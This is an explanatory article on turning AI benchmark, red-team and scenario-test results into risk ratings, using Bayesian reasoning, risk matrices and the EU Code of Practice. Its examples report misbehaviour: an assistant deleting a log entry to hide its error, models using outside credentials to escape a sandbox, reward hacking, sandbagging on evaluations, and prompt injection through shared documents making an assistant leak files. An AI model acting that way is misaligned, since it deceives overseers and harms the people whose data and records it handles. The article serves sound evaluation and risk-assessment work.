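# Combining benchmarks, red teaming and scenario tests into one AI risk level

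## What benchmarks, red teaming and scenario tests measure

Before an AI system goes into use, and often again afterwards, its developer, an outside laboratory or a government institute tests it for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. The results inform decisions about whether to release the system, to whom, and with what protections. Those decisions usually depend on a risk level, such as low or high. The tests usually produce percentages, transcripts of successful attacks and accounts of what a system did in a staged situation, and somebody has to convert these into a risk level.

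Most of this material comes from three kinds of test. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items, scored the same way for every system. In red teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, adapting their approach as they go. In a scenario test, testers place the system in a newly written or generated situation, often with simulated tools and documents, and observe its behaviour.

An imaginary office assistant runs on a large language model and has access to a company's email and files. On a benchmark of 500 harmful requests, it refuses all 500. A red team then works on it for three days and finds that instructions split across two shared documents make it send a confidential file to an outside address in six tries out of ten. In a scenario test where the assistant has made a bookkeeping error and an audit is due, it deletes the log entry that records the error. Even though the testers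 made no mistakes, these results do not settle whether the assistant's risk level is low, given the perfect benchmark score, or high, given the leaked file and the deleted log entry.

### What each result depends on

The assistant's benchmark score is a failure rate of zero on 500 chosen prompts, counted by one scoring rule. Other prompts or another rule could give a different rate for the same assistant. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety evaluations go wrong, lists differences between safety benchmarks, including how they define prohibited content, how many attempts an attacker gets and which model does the grading. It treats safety scores as "protocol-dependent evidence". Kaur (2026) makes the same point more formally in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An observed harm rate depends on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat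 model (who is attacking, and with what means) and how the testers sampled their trials. A stricter grader can therefore raise the rate without any change in the model.

The choice of attacker can greatly change a defender's benchmark score. CAGE 4 is a benchmark for software agents that defend a simulated computer network. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, ran one trained defender against two attackers with the same random seeds. The defender scored about −136 against the benchmark's standard attacker and about −843 against another, called Wrecker. Three published tables rank defenders using only the standard attacker, so they don't show how those defenders would rank against other attackers.

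A successful red-team attack shows that a failure is possible. For the office assistant, at least one attack can use a shared document to leak a file. That attack worked in six of ten tries, which measures how reliable it is once an attacker has found it, but not how many attackers will look for it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that models with excellent benchmark scores still fail under such attacks, but it also criticizes the usual exercise for stopping as soon as the harmful output appears. Testers don't learn whether a user could do anything with the output, and red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search.

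The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that succeed under stated test conditions. Because it looks like a benchmark score, people are tempted to rank systems by it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when the rate is a valid measurement of safety. The paper cites Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which describes red teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can serve as groundwork for automated, quantitative evaluation.

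Language models can also do the attacking. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) used them to attack AI agents over several turns in 21 scenarios, and they succeeded at least once in 15. Most pairings that involved frontier models ran only five times, so the paper cautions that zero successes do not guarantee robustness. Because their developers trained them to refuse harmful work, the attacking models also refuse some strategies that human red-teamers can pursue.

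According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, the designer of a scenario test must specify the preconditions, the effect to watch for, the boundary that the system must not cross, and the point at which the run stops. Graders then label the outcome, preferably from hard records such as network logs and file changes. These tests often expose faults in how the parts of a system fit together, which red teaming of single components misses. But each test covers only its own situation, so a single deletion in a fictional audit can't establish how often deletions would occur.

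Running many scenarios helps testers estimate how often a model misbehaves, but only in situations like those tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic ran its Mythos 5.2 model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The model could solve most of them only by breaking out. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Because most of the scenarios rewarded breaking out, these rates don't measure how often Mythos 5.2 would do the same in ordinary jobs, which is probably less often. Mythos 5.2 also stated a suspicion that it was being evaluated more often than earlier Claude models did, which, according to Anthropic, makes its behaviour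 in real use harder to predict.

These types of test overlap. The testing company Gray Swan keeps a public record, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, that uses attacks from public red-teaming competitions. When a tester fixes a set of such attacks and runs every model against it, the red-team findings become a benchmark. The tracker's November 2026 entry for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon gives a single attempt a 5.7% chance of breaking through the model's chemical-weapons safeguards and a 6.2% chance of breaking through its biological ones. It also reports a reward-hacking rate of 8.0%, which is the share of runs in which the model cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The 8.0% can't be compared with the other two figures because it comes from runs with no attacker.

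### How the three results can all be true

The office assistant's record contains no contradiction. The chance that it fails on a randomly chosen task is a sum over all the situations it meets:

P(failure) = Σ P(situation) × P(failure | situation)

The first factor is how common a situation is, and the second is how often the assistant fails in it. The benchmark sampled 500 situations and found no failures. The red team searched for a situation with a high failure rate and found one with a rate of about 0.6. The scenario test added one more situation, which its designer chose.

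Split-document attacks would add six failures per million tasks if they turned up in one task in 100,000, and 6,000 if they turned up in one task in 100. The red team's finding would be the same in both cases, because none of the three tests measured how common these attacks are.

Frequency is only part of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The same flaw in the office assistant could leak a canteen menu or medical files at the same rate, but the medical leak should get a higher risk level because it would do more harm.

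### Capability, propensity and safeguards

Test results also give evidence about different aspects of the system. Capability is what a system can do, and how well, in specified conditions. Propensity is how it tends to behave. A safeguard is a measure meant to stop the system from causing harm, such as a filter that blocks certain requests.

A single risk level for a model would be ambiguous if the model is released in versions with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users. Mythos has fewer such restrictions, and organisations have to apply to use it. A test of the underlying capability applies to both versions. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets round safeguards, may matter a great deal for Fable but hardly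 at all for Mythos, because a vetted user could simply ask.

Benchmarks with checkable answers are good evidence of capability. In Anthropic's own test, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security. Such a score is a lower bound on what the model can do, because some failures may only be the result of bad prompting. Bengio and colleagues write that evaluators struggle to prove that a system cannot do a dangerous task, because performance depends so heavily on the examples and the prompt. Skilled red-teamers can raise the lower bound by finding better prompts.

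Red teaming and benchmarks that contain known jailbreaks are most informative about safeguards. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% figure measures refusals that OpenAI trained into the model. OpenAI also uses classifiers and after-the-fact detection, so the remaining 8.5% is not the rate at which attackers get through the whole system.

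Scenario tests are especially useful for measuring propensity. A model that stays inside a strong sandbox may be well behaved or unable to get out. Anthropic made the second explanation less plausible for Mythos 5.2 by weakening the sandbox. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes a simulation closer to everyday work, based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more severe kinds of misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with what people intend). That comparison is encouraging, but Astra's rate could still be too high. The overview also describes regression tests against old jailbreaks and new rounds of automated red teaming, so it provides all three kinds of evidence for one system.

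Developers already separate these properties when they argue about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes one claim about covert capabilities, another about the expected harm from known misalignment, and a third about whether mitigations would prevent catastrophic harm. The separation is useful because a capable model with good safeguards and a weak model with none might receive the same risk level, but a newly discovered jailbreak would change only the capable model's rating.

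### The evaluation gap

Benchmarks, red teaming and scenario tests all take place under conditions that differ from real use. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting mismatch the evaluation gap. They say that systems often do well in controlled tests before release but worse in real use, and that the tests often fail to predict what happens after release.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after. A model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, and if the questions were in its training data, it may be repeating memorized answers. In experiments, models have also performed below their ability when evaluated, which is known as sandbagging. Sandbagging is a particular problem for safety evaluations because it can make a dangerous model look harmless.

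Even a sound benchmark may predict little about deployment. In one study the review cites, researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. A medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions also found that models with strong benchmark scores gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

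The remaining limit is that people use AI systems in too many ways for testers to foresee every failure. Even a change as small as putting a harmful request into the past tense has been enough to get around safety training.

A similar problem arises when a red team finds nothing, because, as the review states, "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low". Red teams often miss bugs, especially when they have little access or few resources. Their findings can also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and whether the model has tools. A report of "no critical failures" therefore means little unless it also gives the team's hours, access and skills. Government institutes are still working out common practice in this area. In July 2026, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*,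 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), announced the first best-practice guidance from an international network of such institutes and discussed open problems in testing AI agents.

### From a result to a degree of belief

An imperfect result can still shift a judgement, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift. Its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

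The prior odds are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, before the result is known. The posterior odds are the same ratio after the result is known. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the system is unsafe divided by its probability if the system is acceptable.

Suppose that of 100 comparable office assistants, 20 are unsafe and 80 are acceptable, so the prior odds that an assistant is unsafe are 1 to 4. Suppose also that 80% of the unsafe assistants and 10% of the acceptable ones would delete the log entry in the audit scenario. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8, and the posterior odds are 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. An assistant that deletes the entry therefore has a 67% probability of being unsafe. Counting the assistants gives the same answer, since 16 unsafe and 8 acceptable ones would delete the entry, and 16 out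 of 24 is two thirds.

If an assessor starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a system is unsafe, a test result eight times more likely from an unsafe system raises those odds to 8 to 4, which still leaves one chance in three that the system is acceptable. An assessor who starts at 1 to 99 ends at 8 to 99 after the same result, or about a 7% chance that the system is unsafe. Two assessors can therefore agree on what a scenario test showed and still disagree about the rating because they started with different odds.

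A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the system is unsafe. A clean benchmark result should do this, but the size of the change depends on how common the failure would be in an unsafe system. A successful attack, however alarming the transcript, has a ratio of exactly 1 and leaves the odds unchanged if it works equally well on unsafe and acceptable systems.

Published ratings sometimes change in this way without any calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. The executive summary doesn't give a probability for either level. To assign one, an assessor would first have to define "unsafe" by specifying which harm, to whom, and how often.

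## Defining the harm, the exposure and the rating scale

An assessor who reads the test results before deciding what question the rating should answer can justify almost any rating. The office assistant looks low-risk if the question is whether it obeys harmful requests, and high-risk if the question is whether outsiders can steal data through it. Before reading the results, the assessor should therefore write down what the harm is, who causes it, which system, tools and safeguards are in use, what period the rating covers, and how often the system will meet the conditions for the harm (the exposure). The assessor should also record which test result would change the decision.

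### Turning "cyber risk" into a question that tests can answer

For the office assistant, "cyber risk" could mean several harms. An employee could use the assistant to write malware against another company. An outsider could use it to steal the company's files. The assistant could also damage the company's records without an attacker, as it did when it deleted the log entry. A benchmark of harmful requests is somewhat relevant to the malware risk but barely relevant to stolen files or damaged records.

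Copying a definition from an official document doesn't solve this. The EU's voluntary code, which helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with its AI Act, includes "cyber offence" among its risks. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, for instance by making them much easier for malicious actors to carry out. That suits a company that sells a powerful model to millions of people, but a company that only uses the office assistant would overlook the theft of its own files if it used the same definition.

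Suppose the company worries most about those files. It could define the harm as "the assistant sends a file marked confidential to an address outside the company", which testers can check in the mail log. "Data breach" would be a worse definition because graders would have to argue about whether sending out a harmless file, such as a canteen menu, counts.

The company then describes the attacker: an outsider who can share documents with an employee but has no account on the company's network. The description should include the attacker's skill, time and money, since a three-day red team poorly represents an attacker who has months. Samwald and colleagues, for example, say developers should protect their models from theft by, among others, non-state groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals. These groups spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation and start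 with no access to the target.

The system also needs a description, because safeguards change the answer. The red team tested the assistant without the company's outgoing-mail filter, and its attack worked six times out of ten. Suppose the filter misses one in ten of the files that such attacks send out. Suppose also that the assistant will read 200,000 documents from outsiders over the next twelve months and that one in 10,000 carries an attack of this kind. The exposure is then 20 attacks a year, and

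expected leaks per year = exposure × P(file sent | attack) × P(filter misses it | file sent) = 20 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 1.2

The red team supplied only the 0.6 rate. The number of documents comes from the company's logs. The filter's miss rate has to be tested separately on messages these attacks produced, because an attacker may disguise a file in ways not seen in ordinary leaks. The share of documents that carry an attack is the least reliable estimate. If it were one in 1,000, the company should expect 12 leaks a year, so it would gain more from measuring how common the attacks are than from learning whether the red team's rate is 0.5 or 0.7.

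Finally, the company decides how many leaks it will accept. If the limit is one a year, at most 5% of the 20 attacks may get past both the assistant and its filter. The estimate is 6%, so the assistant narrowly fails. The company could require an employee to approve every email the assistant sends outside the company, and then test again. The company has now narrowed the question of cyber risk to one a red team can try to answer, which is whether this attacker succeeds in more than 5% of attempts against the assistant with its safeguards on.

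The unit of exposure should stay fixed as well. A rate of 1.2 leaks a year is the same as six leaks per million outside documents, but the second figure sounds much safer. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) mentions aviation requirements that the probability of catastrophic failure be below one in a billion per flight hour. An AI developer who reports "one in a billion" without a unit could mean per prompt, per user or per year.

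### What each form of risk level loses

Once the company has its estimate, it has to choose how to express the rating. A full description of a risk would list every scenario with its likelihood and consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) traces this "triplet" to a 1981 paper by Kaplan and Garrick. Any single risk level leaves out part of this description. The table shows the office assistant's 1.2 leaks a year in four forms, assuming an average leak costs €50,000.

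| Form | Rating of the office assistant | What the form loses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70% chance of at least one leak in a year | The number of leaks and the damage from each |
| Expected loss | €60,000 a year | Whether the loss comes from many small harms or one rare disaster |
| Likelihood-by-severity band | 1 to 10 leaks a year, at €10,000 to €100,000 each | The position inside the band |
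| Threshold | More than one leak a year, so crossed | The distance from the threshold |

The 70% is 1 − e^(−1.2), which assumes that leaks occur independently and at a steady rate. With 12 leaks a year, the harm would be ten times greater, but the probability would rise only to just under 100%. Probability is therefore better suited to harms that can happen only once, or that are so bad that what matters is whether they happen at all.

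Expected loss counts every leak and lets the company compare the cost of a safeguard with the loss it prevents. But a one-in-1,000 chance of losing €60 million also has an expected loss of €60,000, even though losing €60 million could bankrupt the company. The company also has to convert harms such as deaths or lost privacy into money or some other common unit before adding them up, and people will disagree about how much each harm should count.

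Bands are common where estimates are rough. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyber-attacks on one grid of likelihood and impact.

A threshold loses the most information, but it makes clear when to act. AIGI (2025), a governance research group at the University of Oxford, argues that deciding which level is "unacceptable" forces people to settle how much risk they will take. It suggests tiers of expected harm, each with its own required safeguards. AI developers usually base their thresholds on capability instead, such as whether a model can carry out a certain kind of attack. These thresholds leave out exposure, safeguards and how far the model is from the threshold. Touzet and colleagues object that capability scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot replace its output, which should be in units of harm and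 likelihood.

Every form in the table also hides uncertainty unless the assessor reports a range. If the company can say only that it will face between 2 and 200 attacks a year, it should expect between 0.12 and 12 leaks, so it can't tell whether the assistant crosses the threshold.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that combines a likelihood band with a severity band to give a risk level. Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that such grids can give a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. The matrix below shows how.

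| Events per year | €1,000–10,000 each | €10,000–100,000 each | €100,000–1 million each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100 | Medium | High | High |
| 1–10 | Low | Medium | High |
| 0.1–1 | Low | Low | Medium |

Suppose a larger company expects its own assistant to leak nine files a year, at €90,000 each, and to delete eleven log entries a year, at €11,000 each. The leaks fall in the middle cell, which is rated medium risk, and the deletions fall in the cell above, which is rated high. Yet the expected loss is €810,000 a year from the leaks and only €121,000 from the deletions. A manager who dealt with the high risk first would be starting with the problem that costs about a seventh as much.

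The mistake arises because the matrix doesn't record where a risk falls within its bands. The leaks are near the top of both their bands, and the deletions are just above the bottom of theirs. Cox also pointed out that a matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, and that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction, perhaps less than 10%, of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

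His harshest conclusion is that a matrix can do worse than a random choice when hazards become rarer as they become more severe. An example is a two-by-two grid where likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.5, and every hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is low on both scales and gets the lowest rating, and its risk is 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14. A hazard with likelihood 0.65 and severity 0.1 gets a higher rating because its likelihood is high, but its risk is only 0.065. In this example, every hazard that is low on both scales has a higher risk than every hazard that is high on one. AI misuse may well have a similar pattern, with many minor frauds and very few catastrophic attacks, so the same reversal could occur in AI risk ratings.

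Defenders of risk matrices can reply that giving each band numerical limits removes part of the problem, because anyone can then work out how wrong the ranking might be. Without limits, one assessor's "likely" may be another's "possible", and that calculation is impossible. In the three-by-three matrix above, medium risks have expected losses between €10,000 and €1 million a year, and high risks start at €100,000, so a medium risk can be at most ten times larger than a high one. Low risks stop at €100,000, so a low risk can never exceed a high one. If each band spanned a factor of three instead of ten, with the same layout, a medium risk could be at most three times larger than a high one.

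That reply is partly right, but the reversals remain, and two risks in the same cell can still differ by a factor of 100. An assessor who has estimates, such as nine leaks at €90,000, should compare the expected losses directly and use the matrix only to display them. Numerical bands are more useful when the assessor can justify "between one and ten a year" but not exactly nine.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

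Assessors of general-purpose AI are often in that position. Probabilistic risk assessment is a method for estimating the likelihood and severity of accidents by tracing the events that lead to them. Nuclear engineers use it to find sequences of failures that could damage a reactor core and to estimate the probability of each. Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted it for AI.

An engineer can estimate the reliability of a power grid from the failure rates of its transformers and breakers, but a neural network has no comparable parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to place likelihood and severity in coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, and put much of their effort into finding hazards that a narrower assessment would miss.

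The hazard analysis starts from a taxonomy with four categories: capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances and impact domains. Domain knowledge is what the system knows about subjects such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, connections and surroundings that let it act, and impact domains are the people, institutions and parts of nature that it could harm. The categories branch through five levels down to individual hazards. These hazards are only examples, so assessors add their own from incident databases, expert advice and catalogues of known attacks. For instance, an assessor who sees "phishing" in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of hackers' techniques, might add the hazard that an AI system could use its knowledge of psychology to write deceptive emails to chosen victims.

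Assessors then examine the entries from several angles. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one property to its highest plausible level while holding the others fixed. For the office assistant, they might ask what could go wrong if it could email anyone without approval but was otherwise unchanged. Competence-incompetence analysis separates harms a system causes by doing something well from harms it causes by failing. The assistant leaks a file competently when it follows an attacker's hidden instructions, and incompetently when it attaches the wrong document to an ordinary email. In aspect interaction analysis, assessors look for properties that are more dangerous in combination. Searching files and sending email may each be fairly harmless alone, but together they let an attacker find and steal a secret.

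The next step is to trace each harm pathway, the chain of events from a property of the system to a harm in the world. For example, the assistant's tendency to follow instructions in shared documents could lead it to leak a patient's medical file, which someone could then use to blackmail the patient. Assessors can work forwards from the property or backwards from the harm. The framework also includes what Wisakanto and colleagues call propagation operators, which describe how a harm grows or changes as it spreads through society.

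For each scenario, assessors choose a likelihood band and a severity band, using tables of concrete reference points so that different people apply the scale in a similar way. They use benchmark results and red-team findings as evidence for these choices, and record their assumptions and uncertainties at every step. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card with a total across all the risks assessed. It can also group the scenarios by topic for readers with different concerns. Whoever uses the report card to make a decision also has to consider other evidence and how much risk is acceptable.

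Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, and they defend the choice by preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes sense for a new general-purpose model whose worst uses nobody has listed, but less so for the company with the office assistant, which already knows which question it needs to answer and can count the documents in its logs. In either case, the written reasons may be the framework's most useful product. They let a critic dispute one assumption without rejecting the whole rating, though they don't make a guess correct.

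### What the EU Code requires

Developers who sign the EU Code commit to a similar sequence of steps. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Code dates from 10 July 2025 and is voluntary, and the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. In September 2026 the Commission still offered that text for download and listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta wasn't on the list. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, will review the Code at least every two years and that signatories may withdraw at any time.

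The AI Act is binding whether or not a developer signs the Code, and adherence to the Code isn't conclusive evidence that a developer has met its legal duties. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and that it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Some of the requests concerned model safety and independent evaluations.

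The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, those "with systemic risk", so it could bind only the developer of the model inside the office assistant, not the company that uses it. Signatories must first write scenarios in which each systemic risk might come about. They must then carry out risk modelling, which Samwald and colleagues define as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which the risk could materialise. The methods must be at least state of the art and draw on the scenarios, but the chapter doesn't prescribe a technique.

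Signatories must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, but they can largely choose the format. A developer may give a word such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. Cox's argument applies here because if two developers both report "moderate" without numerical limits, the AI Office can't tell whose model is riskier.

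The acceptance rules instead use tiers, which signatories normally define for each systemic risk by what the model can do. They may also include the model's propensities or the risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. Signatories may use other criteria if tiers don't suit a risk, except for the four risks that the chapter names: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. The developer has to justify why its tiers keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. To do that, it has to link a capability, such as finding software flaws, to a probability and severity of harm, which requires assumptions about attackers, exposure and safeguards.

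Signatories must leave a safety margin when they apply the criteria. It should allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, for improvements after the assessment, and for people who get round the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the developer may not proceed until it has taken measures such as restricting the release or adding safeguards, and then repeated the assessment.

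AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomes the tiers because they make companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, which leaves them less discretion when a launch is near. But companies still write the tiers, and the chapter sets no maximum probability or loss, so two developers could follow it faithfully and accept very different risks. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, complains that the AI Office relies for enforcement on definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make developers' choices visible, including what they mean by "safe" and when they stop testing, without dictating those choices.

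The chapter does give the AI Office some of the reasoning. The developer's report on each model must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. For the office assistant, a comparable condition would be that attacks appear in more than one in 10,000 outside documents.

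## How much a clean benchmark or a successful attack should count

The office assistant refused all 500 harmful requests in its benchmark, but its true failure rate could still be above zero. An assistant that complies with one harmful request in 1,000 has a 61% chance of refusing all 500. Before relying on the clean result, the company needs to know which failure rates the result makes implausible and how much it should lower the odds that the assistant is unsafe.

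### The upper bound after no failures

Suppose a system fails on each prompt with probability p, and that the outcome on one prompt doesn't affect the next. The chance that it passes all n prompts is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 prompts. For the office assistant's 500 prompts, the bound is 0.6%. If employees send the assistant 10,000 harmful requests a year, the benchmark is good evidence against 100 successes a year, but it can't rule out 50.

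The bound covers only prompts like those in the benchmark. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, a similar benchmark with 400 prompts, to 9,089 questions real users had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the users' questions. This difference is partly by design, since most users aren't attackers. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody can yet say how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

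### How far a clean result moves the odds

An upper bound is not the probability that a system is unsafe. To get that probability, an assessor needs the likelihood ratio of the clean result, which requires two failure rates: p_u for an unsafe system and p_s for an acceptable one. Kaur gives the ratio as

likelihood ratio of no failures = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

Her paper is a preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security company, but the mathematics is simple enough to check. In her main examples, the acceptable system fails half as often as the unsafe one, because she says a halved harm rate is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports. The table applies her formulas to 520 prompts and assumes a 50% chance, before the test, that the system is unsafe.

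| Failure rate if unsafe | Failure rate if acceptable | Ratio after no failures | Chance unsafe after no failures | Ratio after one failure | Chance unsafe after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1.54 | 61% |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 1.95 | 66% |

An unsafe system that fails on 1% of prompts would fail about five times in 520, so a clean result is strong evidence that the system is safe. If the failure rate is 0.1%, an unsafe system would usually pass all 520 prompts, so a clean result lowers the chance that the system is unsafe only from 50% to 44%.

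Kaur also calculates the unsafe system's failure rate at which a clean result and a single failure move the odds equally far. If r is p_s divided by p_u, this rate is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or 0.13% for 520 prompts and a halved harm rate (r = 0.5). A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result below this rate, and weaker evidence above it.

In the first row of the table, where the rate is 1%, a clean result and a single failure both lower the odds that the system is unsafe. The unsafe system would fail about five times and the acceptable one two or three times, so a system that fails once looks more like the acceptable one. Kaur writes that a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one failure, so it lowers the odds further.

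That conclusion depends on accepting a system that fails once in 200 prompts, which nobody would do if a failure meant usable instructions for a biological weapon. One failure can never multiply the odds that a system is unsafe by more than 1/r, so assuming that an acceptable system fails half as often as an unsafe one limits the multiplier to 2 before any testing. Suppose instead that an unsafe system fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.001%. One failure in 520 prompts would then multiply the odds by about 60, raising the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 98%. With no failures, that chance would fall only to 37%.

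A single failure is also much more informative when the question is whether the system can produce a harmful output at all. If testers reproduce the output by a procedure that gives a false alarm 1% of the time, Kaur's ratio is 100. A clean benchmark is weak evidence on that question, because a system that very rarely produces such outputs would also pass.

### How many prompts a rare harm requires

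The same formulas give the number of prompts that testers need. The second column of the table below shows how many prompts it takes for a system with the stated failure rate to have less than a 5% chance of passing cleanly. The other two columns show how many it takes for a clean result to lower the odds by a factor of 10 or 100, again assuming that an acceptable system fails half as often.

| Failure rate if unsafe | Less than 5% chance of a clean pass | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
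|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column applies depends on what a mistake would cost. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe system divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an acceptable one. Releasing has the lower expected cost only if the odds that the system is unsafe are at most 1/L after the test. The clean result must therefore have a likelihood ratio no higher than

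τ = 1 / (L × prior odds)

If the company thinks that releasing an unsafe assistant would be 100 times as bad as a delay, it needs the odds that the assistant is unsafe to be 1 to 100 or lower. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, that requires a ratio of 0.04 or less. With failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, its 500 clean prompts give a ratio of 0.08, which lowers the odds to only about 1 to 50. The company would need 139 more clean prompts, with no failures, to reach 1 to 100.

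Kaur used these calculations to audit eight published test suites, the largest of which has 2,100 prompts. Seven were large enough to give a system with a 1% failure rate less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. None was large enough to do the same for a system with a 0.1% failure rate, which would pass AdvBench 59% of the time. Comparing two models takes even more data, about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites' chances of detecting that drop range from 15% to 59%.

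The audit considers only the size of the suites. Kaur acknowledges that she assumed the failure rates and that the suites measure different things. The smallest, XSTest, tests whether models refuse harmless requests, while the largest, SafetyBench, uses multiple-choice questions. The suites are large enough for common failures but far too small for rare ones, and this broad result doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

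Kaur then argues that if no test can have more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can't even halve the odds for harms rarer than about one in 72,000. She concludes that for such harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. Her proof holds for tests that count failures under a fixed scoring rule, and she says that a better way of drawing out rare failures could change the limit.

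### When 500 prompts are worth fewer than 500

All these numbers assume independent prompts. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

effective number of prompts = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Suppose the office assistant's 500 prompts consist of 20 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the benchmark gives about as much information as 147 independent prompts, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%. Kaur treats this calculation as an approximation and, for reported bounds, recommends a beta-binomial model, which includes the correlation directly.

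Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. That gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% of prompts. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the card didn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640. An estimate of harm in use would need that number, because it depends on how often users receive harmful answers.

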